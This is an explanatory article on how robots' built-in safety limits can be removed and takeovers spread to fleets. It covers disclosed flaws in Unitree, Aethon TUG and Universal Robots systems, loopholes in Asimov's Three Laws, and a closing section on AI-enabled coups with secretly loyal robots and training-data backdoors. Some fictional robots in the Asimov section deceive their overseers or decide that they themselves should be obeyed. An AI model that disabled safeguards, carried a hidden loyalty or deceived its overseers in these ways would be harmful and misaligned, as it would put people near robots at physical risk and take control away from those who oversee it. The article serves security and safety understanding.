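# Removing a robot's built-in limits and spreading the takeover to many robots

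## What limits a robot's behaviour, and who might remove the limits

A robot is a machine in which one or more computers read sensors and drive motors. Makers usually sell robots with built-in limits, which are software rules or hardware devices that stop a robot from doing something its body could do. For example, a factory arm slows down when a person comes close, and a delivery robot keeps to the corridors on its map.

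Removing such a limit has different names depending on who does it. A takeover means gaining the power to command a robot without its owner's or maker's permission. A jailbreak means getting a device or a language model to ignore limits set by its maker, and the person doing it may well own the device. Either becomes more serious when one change can reach many machines. A fleet here means all the robots that share a maker's servers, software or keys, whoever owns them. For example, vacuum cleaners in ten thousand homes can form a single fleet.

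Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which deals with accidents and random faults, from security, which deals with people who cause harm on purpose. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robots that run on learned AI models, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two now converge. An attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can disrupt a distance sensor in the same way and cause the same collision. The distinction still matters for judging limits, because a limit that copes well with a broken sensor may work poorly against a person looking for a way around it.

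### The layers, from the planner down to the motors

Researchers divide robots into layers in several ways. Feng and colleagues use four layers, from the physical parts up to the cloud. *SoK*, a review of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), uses seven and sorts 39 known attacks and 35 defences among them. Knowing where a limit is located helps most in working out who can remove it.

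The planner is at the top. This software, now often a language model, turns a request into a sequence of robot actions, and its limits are written rules. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote such rules for AutoRT, a research system in which large AI models proposed tasks for robots. The rules, partly inspired by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, excluded tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. More recently, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google ran this test itself, and it tested ordinary operation rather than an attack.

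Only this layer can take account of what an action means. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of handing someone a knife, where software that checks distances and forces cannot tell when the handover is dangerous. They object to relying on the planner because rules inside a model put no barrier between its decision and the motors, so the robot still carries out the action if the model errs or someone manipulates it.

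The safety filter sits below the planner and is software that alters any movement that would break a safety condition, such as a minimum distance. The filter in *From Words to Safety* (2025) runs at every control step and uses a mathematical prediction of where the robot is heading to change the planner's commands as little as it can. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. In their proposed design, the filter raises the clearance from 0.3 metres, enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 metre because of the heat, then slows the robot and sends it round to another spot. A cruder rule would freeze the robot while it was still holding the pan. They also require every command to pass through the filter before it reaches the motors. Whether a product meets that requirement depends on where the filter runs, because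 if it shares a computer with the planner, whoever controls that computer can switch off both.

Speed and force settings are simpler. They are numbers that cap how fast and how far a joint may turn and how hard it may push. The arms in AutoRT, for example, stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold. Such settings are easy to test, but they can be just as easy to change. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) examines robots built on ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. These robots usually keep their joint limits in a file on their own storage. An attacker who got into that storage could delete the limits, and the robot could then wreck itself.

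The safety controller is a separate computer or circuit that can slow or stop the robot regardless of the main computer's commands. The emergency-stop button is part of this layer. In the classic arrangement, a sensor, such as a curtain of light beams across an opening, signals the safety controller, which cuts the power through heavy switches. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that cutting the power stops a fixed arm safely but makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone.

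Ding and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, built a test cell of 3 by 1.5 metres around a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. Their certified controller could not simply cut the power, so it sent a wireless stop message, and software on the robot's own computer had to bring the machine to a balanced halt. That computer has no safety rating, which the engineers treat as an obstacle to certification. It is also a security problem, because the final part of the stop on such a humanoid runs on the computer an attacker would most want to control.

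The last set of limits comes from outside the robot. Accounts on the maker's servers determine who may give commands. A geofence keeps a drone or robot inside or outside a mapped area, and the maker may update that map remotely. Online software updates can tighten or remove a limit after the sale. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 for the robot-security company Alias Robotics and found persistent connections that sent audio, images, location and motor data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. Unitree also advertises continuous software updates for the G1. Connections like these let a maker fix a dangerous robot quickly, but they also give the same access to anyone who takes control of the servers.

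Makers now tend to recommend using several layers of safeguards together. Google DeepMind (2026) advises users of its Gemini Robotics On-Device model to put a reasoning model above it for judgements about meaning and to keep lower-level safeguards underneath. AutoRT already combined written rules and force limits with a human supervisor who kept every active robot in sight and held a physical switch to turn it off. However, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that in a layered system, a guarantee at one level can fail silently because of something at another. For example, a filter meant to keep a robot one metre from people can't do so reliably if a lower-level fault gives it the wrong positions for them.

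### The terms of a takeover

Firmware is the software that runs a device's hardware. Replacing it can change every limit that isn't enforced by separate hardware. Root access is full control of a computer, including the ability to change or delete any of its software. On a robot with one main computer, a person with root access can therefore change the planner's rules, the safety filter and the settings files.

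A signed update is new software that a device accepts only if a cryptographic signature proves who issued it. The maker signs with a secret key, so the protection fails if someone else gets the key. A message broker is a server that passes commands and status reports between robots and their apps. A command from an owner's phone may go through a broker in another country, even if the robot is in the next room. If the broker checks permissions badly, one customer's commands can reach another customer's robot.

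A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. A botnet is many hijacked machines run by one controller. The two are often used together, but a worm can spread without a controller, and an attacker can build a botnet without a worm by breaking into machines one at a time.

### Who might want the limits gone

Moulard and colleagues classify the people and systems around a robot by whether they are human, whether they are next to it or working remotely, and whether they can write and install software or only use what is already there. Their list runs from the ordinary user beside the robot to the developer of a cloud service connected to it. It is a good guide to what people can access, but it leaves out their motives, and two people with the same access may want to remove quite different limits.

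A remote attacker starts with an internet connection and no permission to access the robot, and can get in through servers, phone apps or remote administration tools. The attacker may then gain control of the robot's software, but cannot rewire a safety circuit without physical access.

Someone within radio range can also get in through the robot's own Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of two four-legged and two humanoid Unitree models. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gives a nearby attacker root access.

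An owner who wants more from a robot has physical possession, a valid account and plenty of time, which is a large advantage over an outside attacker. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The token also gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. Azdoufal had not set out to take over anything, so his case is hard to place in a scheme that separates owners from attackers.

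An owner who thinks the robot should be free has the same means as the hobbyist but would use them differently. This owner would care little about a speed cap and would instead target the rules that make the robot obey, the accounts through which people command it and perhaps the off switch. Such a person might also want to free other people's robots, which the hobbyist has no reason to do. This type of owner is familiar from fiction, but Moulard and colleagues do not list it separately. Their "power user" category covers both the liberator and the hobbyist.

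An insider at the maker does not need to break in, because some employees must operate the systems that deliver new software, and those systems are designed to write to the robots' storage. An insider who can also sign updates can issue a harmful one that every robot accepts as genuine.

A state can hire remote attackers, recruit an insider, or buy a robot and study it for a year. It may also be able to use its own laws to order a company to hand over access, which none of the other attackers can do, so the threat model has to include where the maker's servers and staff are located.

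### Four steps that need separate evidence

The alarming scenario in which someone removes one robot's limits and soon controls many robots requires four different achievements, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all four.

The attacker or owner first has to remove the limits on at least one robot. This may mean removing only one layer of limits, so it matters which one. For example, someone might use prompts to make a planner ignore its rules while the force limits stay in place.

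The change also has to last. Prompts that get a planner to ignore its limits in one conversation may have no effect in the next. A firmware change can survive a restart, but the maker's next update may overwrite it unless the intruder has also blocked updates.

Spreading a takeover to other robots is a further problem. A worm needs robots that share a flaw and can reach one another by radio or over a network. An attacker who exploits a fault in a broker doesn't need a worm, because that server is already connected to the whole fleet. In the Unitree case, researchers disclosed a flaw that gives root access to a robot. They also said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby, creating a "robot botnet", but they were describing what the flaw would allow, not reporting an actual outbreak.

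The last step is to direct the robots together. A botnet of home routers only has to send traffic, but robots also have to be in the right place, with charged batteries, a clear path and bodies suited to the task. Taking over ten thousand vacuum cleaners would not give an attacker robots that can do other kinds of physical work.

These steps do not have to happen in order. Someone who controls a fleet's servers may direct many robots at once without removing any of their limits, by sending commands that the robots would accept from their owners.

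Researchers disagree about how much real evidence exists. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had targeted humanoids, but they argue that shipped designs already contain the weaknesses. Their security maturity scores for three humanoids ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Mayoral-Vilches objects that frameworks of this kind categorise threats that remain largely hypothetical, and that taking real robots apart reveals faults no model would have predicted. The objection is fair, because a maturity score compares a robot's defences with a catalogue of attacks and cannot show how often anyone will try them. A teardown, however, gives solid facts about one design but not much information about others.

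### A hospital delivery robot

Aethon's TUG robot carries medicines and supplies around hospitals. It navigates with a built-in map and sensors, and communicates with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors over Wi-Fi (Paganini, 2022, *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*). It can carry up to 600 kilograms at just under 3 kilometres an hour (Sophos, *Five critical bugs fixed in automatic hospital robot control system*), and some versions have locked drawers for medicines. A hospital may run two or three dozen of them.

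Researchers at Cynerio, a healthcare security company, traced the robots' network traffic to the server that commands them and found five flaws in it. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, rates the worst at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. That flaw let anyone who could reach the server over the network take control of the robots without logging in. Another let an outsider create administrator accounts. Cynerio warned that an attacker could crash robots into staff and visitors or send them into restricted areas (HIT Consultant, 2022). CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, and Aethon fixed them in Version 24 of the server software.

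The table shows what each person could reach on such a robot. The server flaws are confirmed for versions before 24, but the other entries are inferences from what each person holds.

| Person | Starts with | Limits within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | An internet connection | Accounts and movement commands, if the old server was exposed to the internet |
| Someone within radio range | The hospital's Wi-Fi signal | The same, after getting onto the network that carries the robots' traffic |
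| Owner who wants more (the hospital or its technician) | An administrator account and the robot itself | Accounts, routes, onboard software and settings; safety circuits too, with tools |
| Owner who thinks the robot should be free | The same account and robot | The same layers, with the link to the command server as a likely first target |
| Insider at Aethon | The update system | Every limit held in software, at each hospital that installs the update |
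| State | Any position above, perhaps with legal power over the maker | Whatever the chosen position reaches |

CISA's advisory confirms "full control of robot functions" through the server, but does not state whether a command from there could push a TUG past its normal speed or override an emergency stop. If a command could override the stop, a nurse in a corridor of patients would be unable to halt a misdirected robot that weighs several hundred kilograms when loaded.

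To make the repair, Aethon checked every site that used the product and updated the systems, which at some hospitals included replacing firmware. A dishonest employee could use the same access to install harmful software across those sites.

The TUG's command server ran on the hospital's own network, so a firewall could shield it and an intruder would have had to attack hospitals one by one. Other delivery robots take their orders through the maker's servers. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker claims to have gained control of Pudu Robotics' delivery robots through the company's servers. Restaurants, hotels and schools use Pudu's robots, and hospitals use them to deliver medicines. A fault in the maker's server can cost a hospital control of its robots even if the hospital has completely locked down its own network.

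## Asimov's Three Laws and how his own stories get past them

The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction have much stronger limits than a hospital delivery robot. Their maker builds three rules into the brain itself, and removing them would leave a brain that doesn't work, so stealing a password or opening the casing wouldn't help. Even so, Asimov spent more than forty years writing stories in which people, and sometimes the robots themselves, get past the rules.

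The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov first stated the three laws in *Runaround* (1942), where the plot depends on a conflict between the Second and Third. A robot on Mercury with an unusually strong Third Law is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. It circles endlessly because the danger drives it back whenever it follows the order and gets too close.

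### Why nobody can simply delete the Laws

Asimov's robots think with "positronic brains", an invented kind of computer. Roger Clarke, who analysed the Laws for computing professionals, notes that Asimov made the Laws part of the architecture of these brains. In *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of linked stories, the robot company's chief mathematician, Peter Bogert, explains that without the First Law the brain's equations would have no real solutions and the brain would be completely unstable. In the later novel *The Caves of Steel*, a roboticist estimates that reworking the theory of the brain from scratch would take a century.

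Asimov was not consistent about this. In his early stories the Laws are carefully engineered safeguards, and only later do they become inseparable from the mathematics. Bogert's company has also shortened the First Law in a few robots, which made their brains less stable but, he insists, still safe. So the company can weaken the Law without ruining the brain, even though removing the Law would ruin it. Other writers dropped the claim that a robot's brain needs the Laws. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* describes Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequel *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), in which an experimental robot has no laws and develops its own ethics.

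The real robots described so far do not depend on their limits in this way. A robot built on ROS 2, for example, can still move without its joint limits.

### The maker weakens the First Law

The shortened Law comes from "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a story in *I, Robot*. Technicians at a research station on an asteroid sometimes work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless to them for short periods but destroys a robot's brain. Robots kept rushing in to drag the technicians out. Ordering them to stay away didn't work, because robots obey orders under the Second Law, which the First Law overrides. The government therefore had the company build a few robots with only half of the First Law. These robots may not harm a human being, but they don't have to prevent harm from other causes.

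Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, works out how such a robot could kill. It could drop a heavy weight above a man, and this would not count as harming him because the robot would know it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, and the shortened Law would allow that. Bogert calls this far-fetched, and no robot in the story does it.

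An irritated physicist tells one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, to lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 unaltered robots of the same model waiting on a cargo ship. The company had left serial numbers off the whole model to keep the change secret, so nobody can tell the robots apart.

Calvin tries to identify Nestor 10 by its behaviour. She drops a weight towards a seated man, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots jump up to save him, the unaltered ones because they must and Nestor 10 because it is pretending to be one of them. She then tells the robots that there are electric cables between them and the man, and that touching a cable will kill them. She expects the unaltered robots to run to their deaths and only Nestor 10 to stay seated, but all 63 stay seated. One of them had suggested the night before that a robot that died on the way could not save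 the man, or anyone else later. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 is talking the others into behaving as it does.

The 62 robots that sit still have the complete First Law, but an argument that spreads through the whole group in one night stops them from acting on it. Calvin keeps the robots from talking to one another before the next test. She catches Nestor 10 because it has learned at the station to tell harmless infrared rays from gamma rays. The other robots sit still for fear of gamma rays, but Nestor 10 recognises the rays as infrared and starts forward. It then moves to attack her, and a burst of real gamma rays destroys it.

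In this story, the state wants a robot with fewer limits, so it offers the company a fortune and threatens anti-robot legislation if the company refuses. Stronger protection against outsiders would not have changed the outcome, because nobody breaks in.

### The rule stays the same but the robot's beliefs are false

Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) is a murder mystery based on robots' false beliefs. On the planet Solaria, where robots do all the work, the detective Elijah Baley points out that people misquote the First Law. A robot can avoid only the harm it knows about, so the Law forbids only actions that, *to its knowledge*, will hurt someone.

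The roboticist Jothan Leebig exploits this. He tricks a security chief's robots into poisoning the man's drink. He also instructs a household robot to detach its arm and hand it to a woman during a quarrel with her husband, and she beats him to death with it. Baley explains that a criminal can divide a harmful job among several robots so that none knows enough to recognise the harm. One robot could mix a liquid into a jug of water without knowing it was poison, and a second could serve the water without knowing anything had been added. A communication network links Solaria's millions of robots, so the person giving the orders could be anywhere on the planet.

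Leebig is also working on spaceships controlled by positronic brains. Such a ship would carry no crew or life-support equipment, so its brain could assume that other ships were empty too. It could then destroy them, crews included, without knowingly harming a human.

The First Law's ban doesn't stop any of this because it depends on what the robot believes. Its logical form is "if H and D, then not A", where H means "that is a human being", D means "this action would harm it" and A means taking the action. If the robot believes that either H or D is false, the rule doesn't forbid the action. Both robots follow the rule as written, but each acts on a false belief. The robot that serves the poison wrongly believes that D is false, and the warship wrongly believes that H is false because it thinks nobody is on board.

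Inspecting a robot's rules can reveal that someone changed them, but not that the robot has been misled about the facts they depend on. An inspector who compared Nestor 10's First Law with the original would find half of it missing, while the First Law in Leebig's warship would match the original word for word. In a real robot, a cryptographic signature on the file containing the rules could reveal that someone had edited them, but not that the robot had mistaken a person for an object. The two methods also require different access, since only the maker could shorten the First Law, but anyone whose orders the robots obey could use Leebig's method with the drink.

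### Who counts as human

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of Solaria have left the planet, but millions of their robots remain. The robots recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, and several ships from other worlds have been destroyed after landing there. The robots still obey the Three Laws, but the Laws no longer protect most of humanity. Overseer robots also tell lower-ranking ones whether a particular creature is human, so changing the definition in one overseer could change the behaviour of every robot below it.

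Narrowing the definition of "people" arguably does change a law against harming them, and a court would treat the result as a different law. But the distinction between rule and definition still matters in a machine, because the two may be stored in different places and different people may be able to edit them. Some present-day planners also follow written rules that depend on other software to identify people. Asimov sometimes blurred the line between definitions and facts. In *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, a robot's master belongs to a society that has bred its people to be uniformly tall. He persuades the robot that a much shorter man isn't human, and the robot almost kills the man.

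The fourth story, "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", has no such master. It appeared in the May 1974 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, according to Worlds Without End's *…That Thou Art Mindful of Him!* The story begins with the sensible concern that a robot that must obey every human being will also obey foolish and irresponsible ones. The company therefore designs the George series, robots that start by obeying everyone and gradually learn to judge whose orders deserve more weight.

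Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, discuss what the Laws mean by a human being. They decide that a logical definition need not mention a living body. They conclude that they are the only true humans because they are the most advanced thinkers on the planet, and that the Laws therefore require robots to protect and obey the two of them. At the end they go into hibernation to wait for the time when robots will rule.

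The company's original problem is hard to avoid. An intruder can command a robot that obeys anyone, without altering it. If the robot instead has to judge whom to obey, it may judge wrongly, and its maker may not learn how it reasons until it acts.

Two robots in *Robots and Empire* go further and infer a "Zeroth Law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole and takes priority over the First Law. This changes the rules rather than the facts, although no engineer made the change. One of the robots then alters a man's mind to stop a plot against Earth, and the strain of breaking the First Law for an uncertain benefit destroys the robot's brain. In a later novel, the surviving robot admits that in practice they could never decide what harms humanity, because humanity, unlike an individual person, is an abstraction.

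### Could anyone build the Laws?

Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, argue that engineers could not implement the Laws as written. Robin Murphy works on rescue robots, and David Woods studies how people work with automated systems. They object that robots cannot infallibly recognise people, understand their intentions or interpret a scene. Many robots of the time detected people indirectly through heat and movement, which worked only in restricted settings. A robot also cannot tell whether its internal model matches the world around it. Leebig would deliberately create this problem in his warship.

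For Murphy and Woods, a more important objection is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, although a robot is legally a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable when it hurts someone. They call Asimov's approach "functional morality" because it assumes that the robot can make moral decisions. They contrast it with "operational morality", which connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who designed, bought and deployed it. On this view, the main question about Nestor 10 is who approved its shortened First Law and who kept it secret.

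In 2009, Murphy and Woods objected to the Second Law on the grounds that computers did not understand open-ended conversation. That objection is weaker now that planners based on language models turn ordinary requests into robot actions. Their comments on the Third Law have held up better. Since the 1960s, engineers have known how to make onboard software block a dangerous movement, such as driving into an obstacle, unless the operator explicitly insists. Murphy and Woods suspect that this early form of safety filter did not spread further because the extra sensors cost money and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

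The usual reply is that it makes little sense to criticise the Laws as an engineering specification, because Asimov wrote them to fail in interesting ways. Murphy and Woods largely agree, and call the Laws a clever literary device for exploring the gap between what people want from robots and what robots can do. In *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), a press release from Ohio State University, Woods adds that Asimov never intended engineers to follow the Laws to the letter. Murphy and Woods object to people treating the Laws as a guide to real robots. Many people seem to do so. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the website of her rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR, Murphy reported that their article was already bringing in hate mail.

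Asimov took the Laws seriously. In 1981 he wrote that they were the only way for rational people to deal with robots, and compared them to the principles behind any good tool, which should be safe, do its job and not fall apart. Clarke thinks the stories prove him wrong, because together they show that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain a robot. That is a lot to conclude from fiction, since Asimov chose which failures to write about and his plots can't show how often robots would fail. But the stories do show that better perception would not be enough to make the Laws reliable, because his robots still serve poison even though they recognise people, understand speech and cannot have their Laws completely removed.

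Murphy and Woods propose three laws of their own. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third gives it enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. Under the second law, a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's confirmation. But the robot would still have to know who was giving the order. A hacker using a stolen administrator's account would appear to have the administrator's role, so the robot would be following the second law if it obeyed.

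## Five views on whether built-in limits can hold

Murphy and Woods wanted to hold people, not robots, responsible for safety. Their view leaves open which people should set a robot's limits, and whether the limits would hold against someone determined to remove them. Safety engineers, security researchers, owners who modify their machines, researchers who study coups, and sceptics about the whole threat give different answers. They disagree partly about engineering and partly about who should be in charge. Some people belong to more than one group.

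### Safety engineers: enforce the limits below the planner

Safety engineers and many developers of robot AI think limits can last if a system below the planner enforces them and an independent party checks them. A speed cap is easier to check than a language model, because an engineer can measure how fast the arm moves but can't test the model on every request it might receive. Kim and colleagues' safety filter and Ding and colleagues' certified controller both follow this reasoning.

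Industrial arms that work next to people already have limits of this kind. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), a post by the security researcher Lucas Apa, lists the limits built into Universal Robots' arms. They cap the arm's speed, its momentum and the force it can exert on a person in a collision. They also keep sharp tools from pointing towards the operator and stop the arm from crossing virtual planes that mark out its workspace. An emergency button or a sensor can switch the arm into a more restricted mode. These functions all work without information about the arm's task, so they still apply when a planner gets the task wrong or someone manipulates the planner.

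The installer provides the independent check. Universal Robots regards an arm as an incomplete machine until another company, called the integrator, has installed it for a particular job. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole system, as many countries require by law, then chooses the safety settings and protects them with a password. Under the maker's user guide, if anyone changes a safety setting, "the complete robot system shall be considered new", and the integrator must update the risk assessment and the approval.

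The best argument for this approach is that the engineer doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. A working force cap protects a worker's hand equally well from a programming error, a misleading prompt and a malicious command.

The procedures around the caps are weaker because they work only if people follow them. A conscientious technician will repeat the risk assessment after raising a speed cap, but an intruder won't. Universal Robots does list unauthorised changes to the safety settings among the hazards that integrators must consider. Engineers also have less experience with humanoids than with arms, and *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to weaknesses in humanoid safety algorithms.

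### Security researchers: no limit outlasts control of the computer

"Robots are only safe if secure," Mayoral-Vilches told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, in an article that the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society republished. On this view, a safety assessment is valid only while the robot is running the settings the integrator chose. Once an intruder with root access changes those settings, the assessment no longer applies, and the people working beside the robot have no way of knowing.

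Apa and his colleague Cesar Cerrudo made the best-known case for this view in 2017. Working for the security company IOActive, they examined more than a dozen robots from several makers and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. They then combined six flaws in the software of Universal Robots' arms to change the safety limits over a network and disable the emergency buttons and sensors. Apa prepared the demonstration on the maker's simulator, using the arm's real control software, and in the video the arm swings wildly. The demonstration injured nobody, but Apa cites a study by a Montreal robotics laboratory that found even a slow-moving arm from this range has enough force to fracture a skull.

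Some of the robots needed no such effort. Cerrudo said in Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* that he and Apa were "just using vendor-supplied tools" to make them move. They had not broken anything, because the makers had never restricted who could use the tools. In Security Today's *Industrial Robots IoT Cybersecurity Nightmare* (2017), Cerrudo said this worried him more in arms designed to share a workspace, because they can lift heavy loads and have workers all around them, while older industrial robots usually work away from people. He and Apa also warned that a hacked robot can act as an "insider threat", a phrase that IBTimes UK's *Watch researchers 'easily' hack popular robot to violently stab a tomato* quotes from their first paper. A robot inside a factory or home can see, hear and reach things that an outside attacker cannot.

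These researchers also doubt that makers will fix the problem without pressure. In IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), Apa reports that four of the six makers he and Cerrudo contacted in 2017 replied. Two of them promised repairs but never made them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. By contrast, Stefano Zanero, whose team hacked an ABB industrial robot, told Dark Reading that ABB issued a patch quickly. He thought makers of industrial robots were more likely to respond because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. A household robot that stops working costs its maker far less.

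Apa thinks attacks have since become much easier. In 2026 he and Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company, tested three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that a person wears). The team gave an AI agent access to each robot and told it only the product's name. The agent found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. The exoskeleton, for example, accepted motor commands from up to 70 metres away without checking who sent them.

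Apa concludes that robots used to be protected by the expertise needed to attack them, and that this expertise is now available to anyone who can run such an agent. The test doesn't quite show that, because experienced people guided the agent and stepped in when it reached the makers' servers. IOActive and Alias Robotics sell robot security services, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Even so, other researchers can check the flaws, and Apa found the same types of flaw in 2026 as in 2017.

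A maker's investment in security doesn't guarantee that a built-in limit will hold. Mayoral-Vilches found two layers of encryption on the Unitree G1, along with critical vulnerabilities. Andreas Makris, who helped find the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, says that "there will never be a 100 percent secure system". If he is right, a maker has to keep defending a limit for as long as the robot is in use.

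In 2017, Apa and Cerrudo defeated safety functions whose settings were stored in a file on the robot arm's own computer. Their demonstration does not support the broader claim that no limit survives, because it does not apply to circuits that cut the power without using any software. Safety engineers rely on such circuits because they do not depend on software.

### Owners who modify their machines: the buyer should decide

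Some owners see removing a limit as their right, while engineers and security researchers treat it as a failure. Owners argued this most openly in 2017, in a dispute with the Chinese drone maker DJI. Murison (2017) reports in *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy* that DJI had expanded its geofences two years earlier, after drones came close to aircraft near airports and one crashed on the White House lawn. In May 2017 the company announced that owners would have to activate their drones through a DJI account after the next firmware update. Unactivated drones would lose their live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up.

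One angry customer wrote on Facebook that the use of a product "should be strictly between the user and his government", and that the manufacturer should have no say. On this view, drones need rules, but aviation law already sets them, and the state can punish people who break them, as it punishes speeding drivers even though carmakers don't cap their cars at the speed limit. A company has no such authority, and this one was adding restrictions to machines that people had already paid for. DJI also admitted that its zones did not always match the official ones, so a geofence could block a legal flight.

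Commercial pilots complained that the updates sometimes grounded them in front of clients. The security consultant Kevin Finisterre had permission to fly in his local restricted zone, but DJI's system still stopped him. He said DJI had entered a "digital arms race" with its own customers by forcing them to log in and blocking their return to older software. Finisterre later worked with Makris on the Unitree flaw, so he has argued both that makers should secure their robots better and that they should not lock out owners.

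These positions are compatible. Mayoral-Vilches says of Unitree's robots that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". When a maker ignores reports of a flaw, the owner may be the only person with a reason to repair it. If the robot accepted no changes from its owner, the owner could neither remove a limit nor repair the flaw.

Brendan Schulman, then DJI's head of global policy, replied that only "a very small minority" of customers were trying to get around the limits. He said verified users could unlock many zones instantly, and DJI processed requests for the most sensitive ones within a few days. Murison sided with DJI and answered the comparison with cars. He argued that a speeding driver shares the danger, while a drone pilot can be miles away and almost impossible to identify. A court had also recently overturned the US rule requiring hobbyists to register their drones. Punishment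 works only if the police can find the pilot, so he thought prevention mattered more for drones.

Murison's reply is convincing for a machine that flies over strangers. It is less convincing for a robot vacuum in its owner's living room, where the person who removes the limit also bears most of the risk. The case for letting owners remove limits therefore depends on who else the robot can reach.

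The pilots wanted the freedom to use their drones as they liked. An owner who thinks the robot itself should be free might unlock it with the same software, but could not accept their argument, because it treats the robot as the buyer's property.

### Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar: the danger comes from people in charge

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are less worried about hackers than about robots that work exactly as their commander intends. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a small group could use AI to seize a country because its members hold high office or helped design the systems. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explained the reasoning in an interview with Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

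Davidson's argument begins with how military coups succeed. He follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters need to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new government, so they seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest oppose the coup, because the opponents don't know how many others agree with them and nobody wants to be the first to resist.

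Anyone who seizes power still needs many people to cooperate. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where widespread discontent led a military government to hand power back. A head of state who tries to remove the courts' and parliament's checks on his power also needs officials to carry out his orders and supporters to defend them. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president who wanted to stage a coup could expect little help from them.

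Sufficiently capable AI would remove this obstacle, because a leader could replace reluctant people with systems that follow orders. Davidson's most extreme example is a military robot that can fully replace a human soldier. He says that under current law it "might be completely legal" to program such robots simply to follow the head of state. The current United States army would probably refuse to help with a coup, but whether a robot army helped would depend on how someone had programmed it.

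There are several ways to get control of such an army. One is to openly hold the office that the robots obey. The leader could also keep the most powerful AI away from opponents and use it to outmanoeuvre them. Third, someone involved in building the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, training them to behave normally while secretly serving that person. The robots would enter government service with their stated limits apparently in order, and their commanders would not know whom they really served.

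Filan suggested that a plotter would need nearly all the systems to be loyal. Davidson disagreed, arguing that it would be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An army that stops during a coup therefore leaves the plotters unopposed, even though safety engineers usually treat stopping as the safe response when a machine is unsure. They do so because stopping a machine such as a factory arm protects the worker next to it.

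This is a forecast, and it depends on robots far more capable than those demonstrated above. The evidence so far concerns hidden behaviour in AI models, not in robots. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish hidden loyalties from simpler "backdoors", in which a phrase or sign triggers harmful behaviour. They imagine, for example, a military system that refuses to attack anything displaying a certain marker. They consider simple backdoors feasible already, citing research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create one in models of several sizes. But they judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations.

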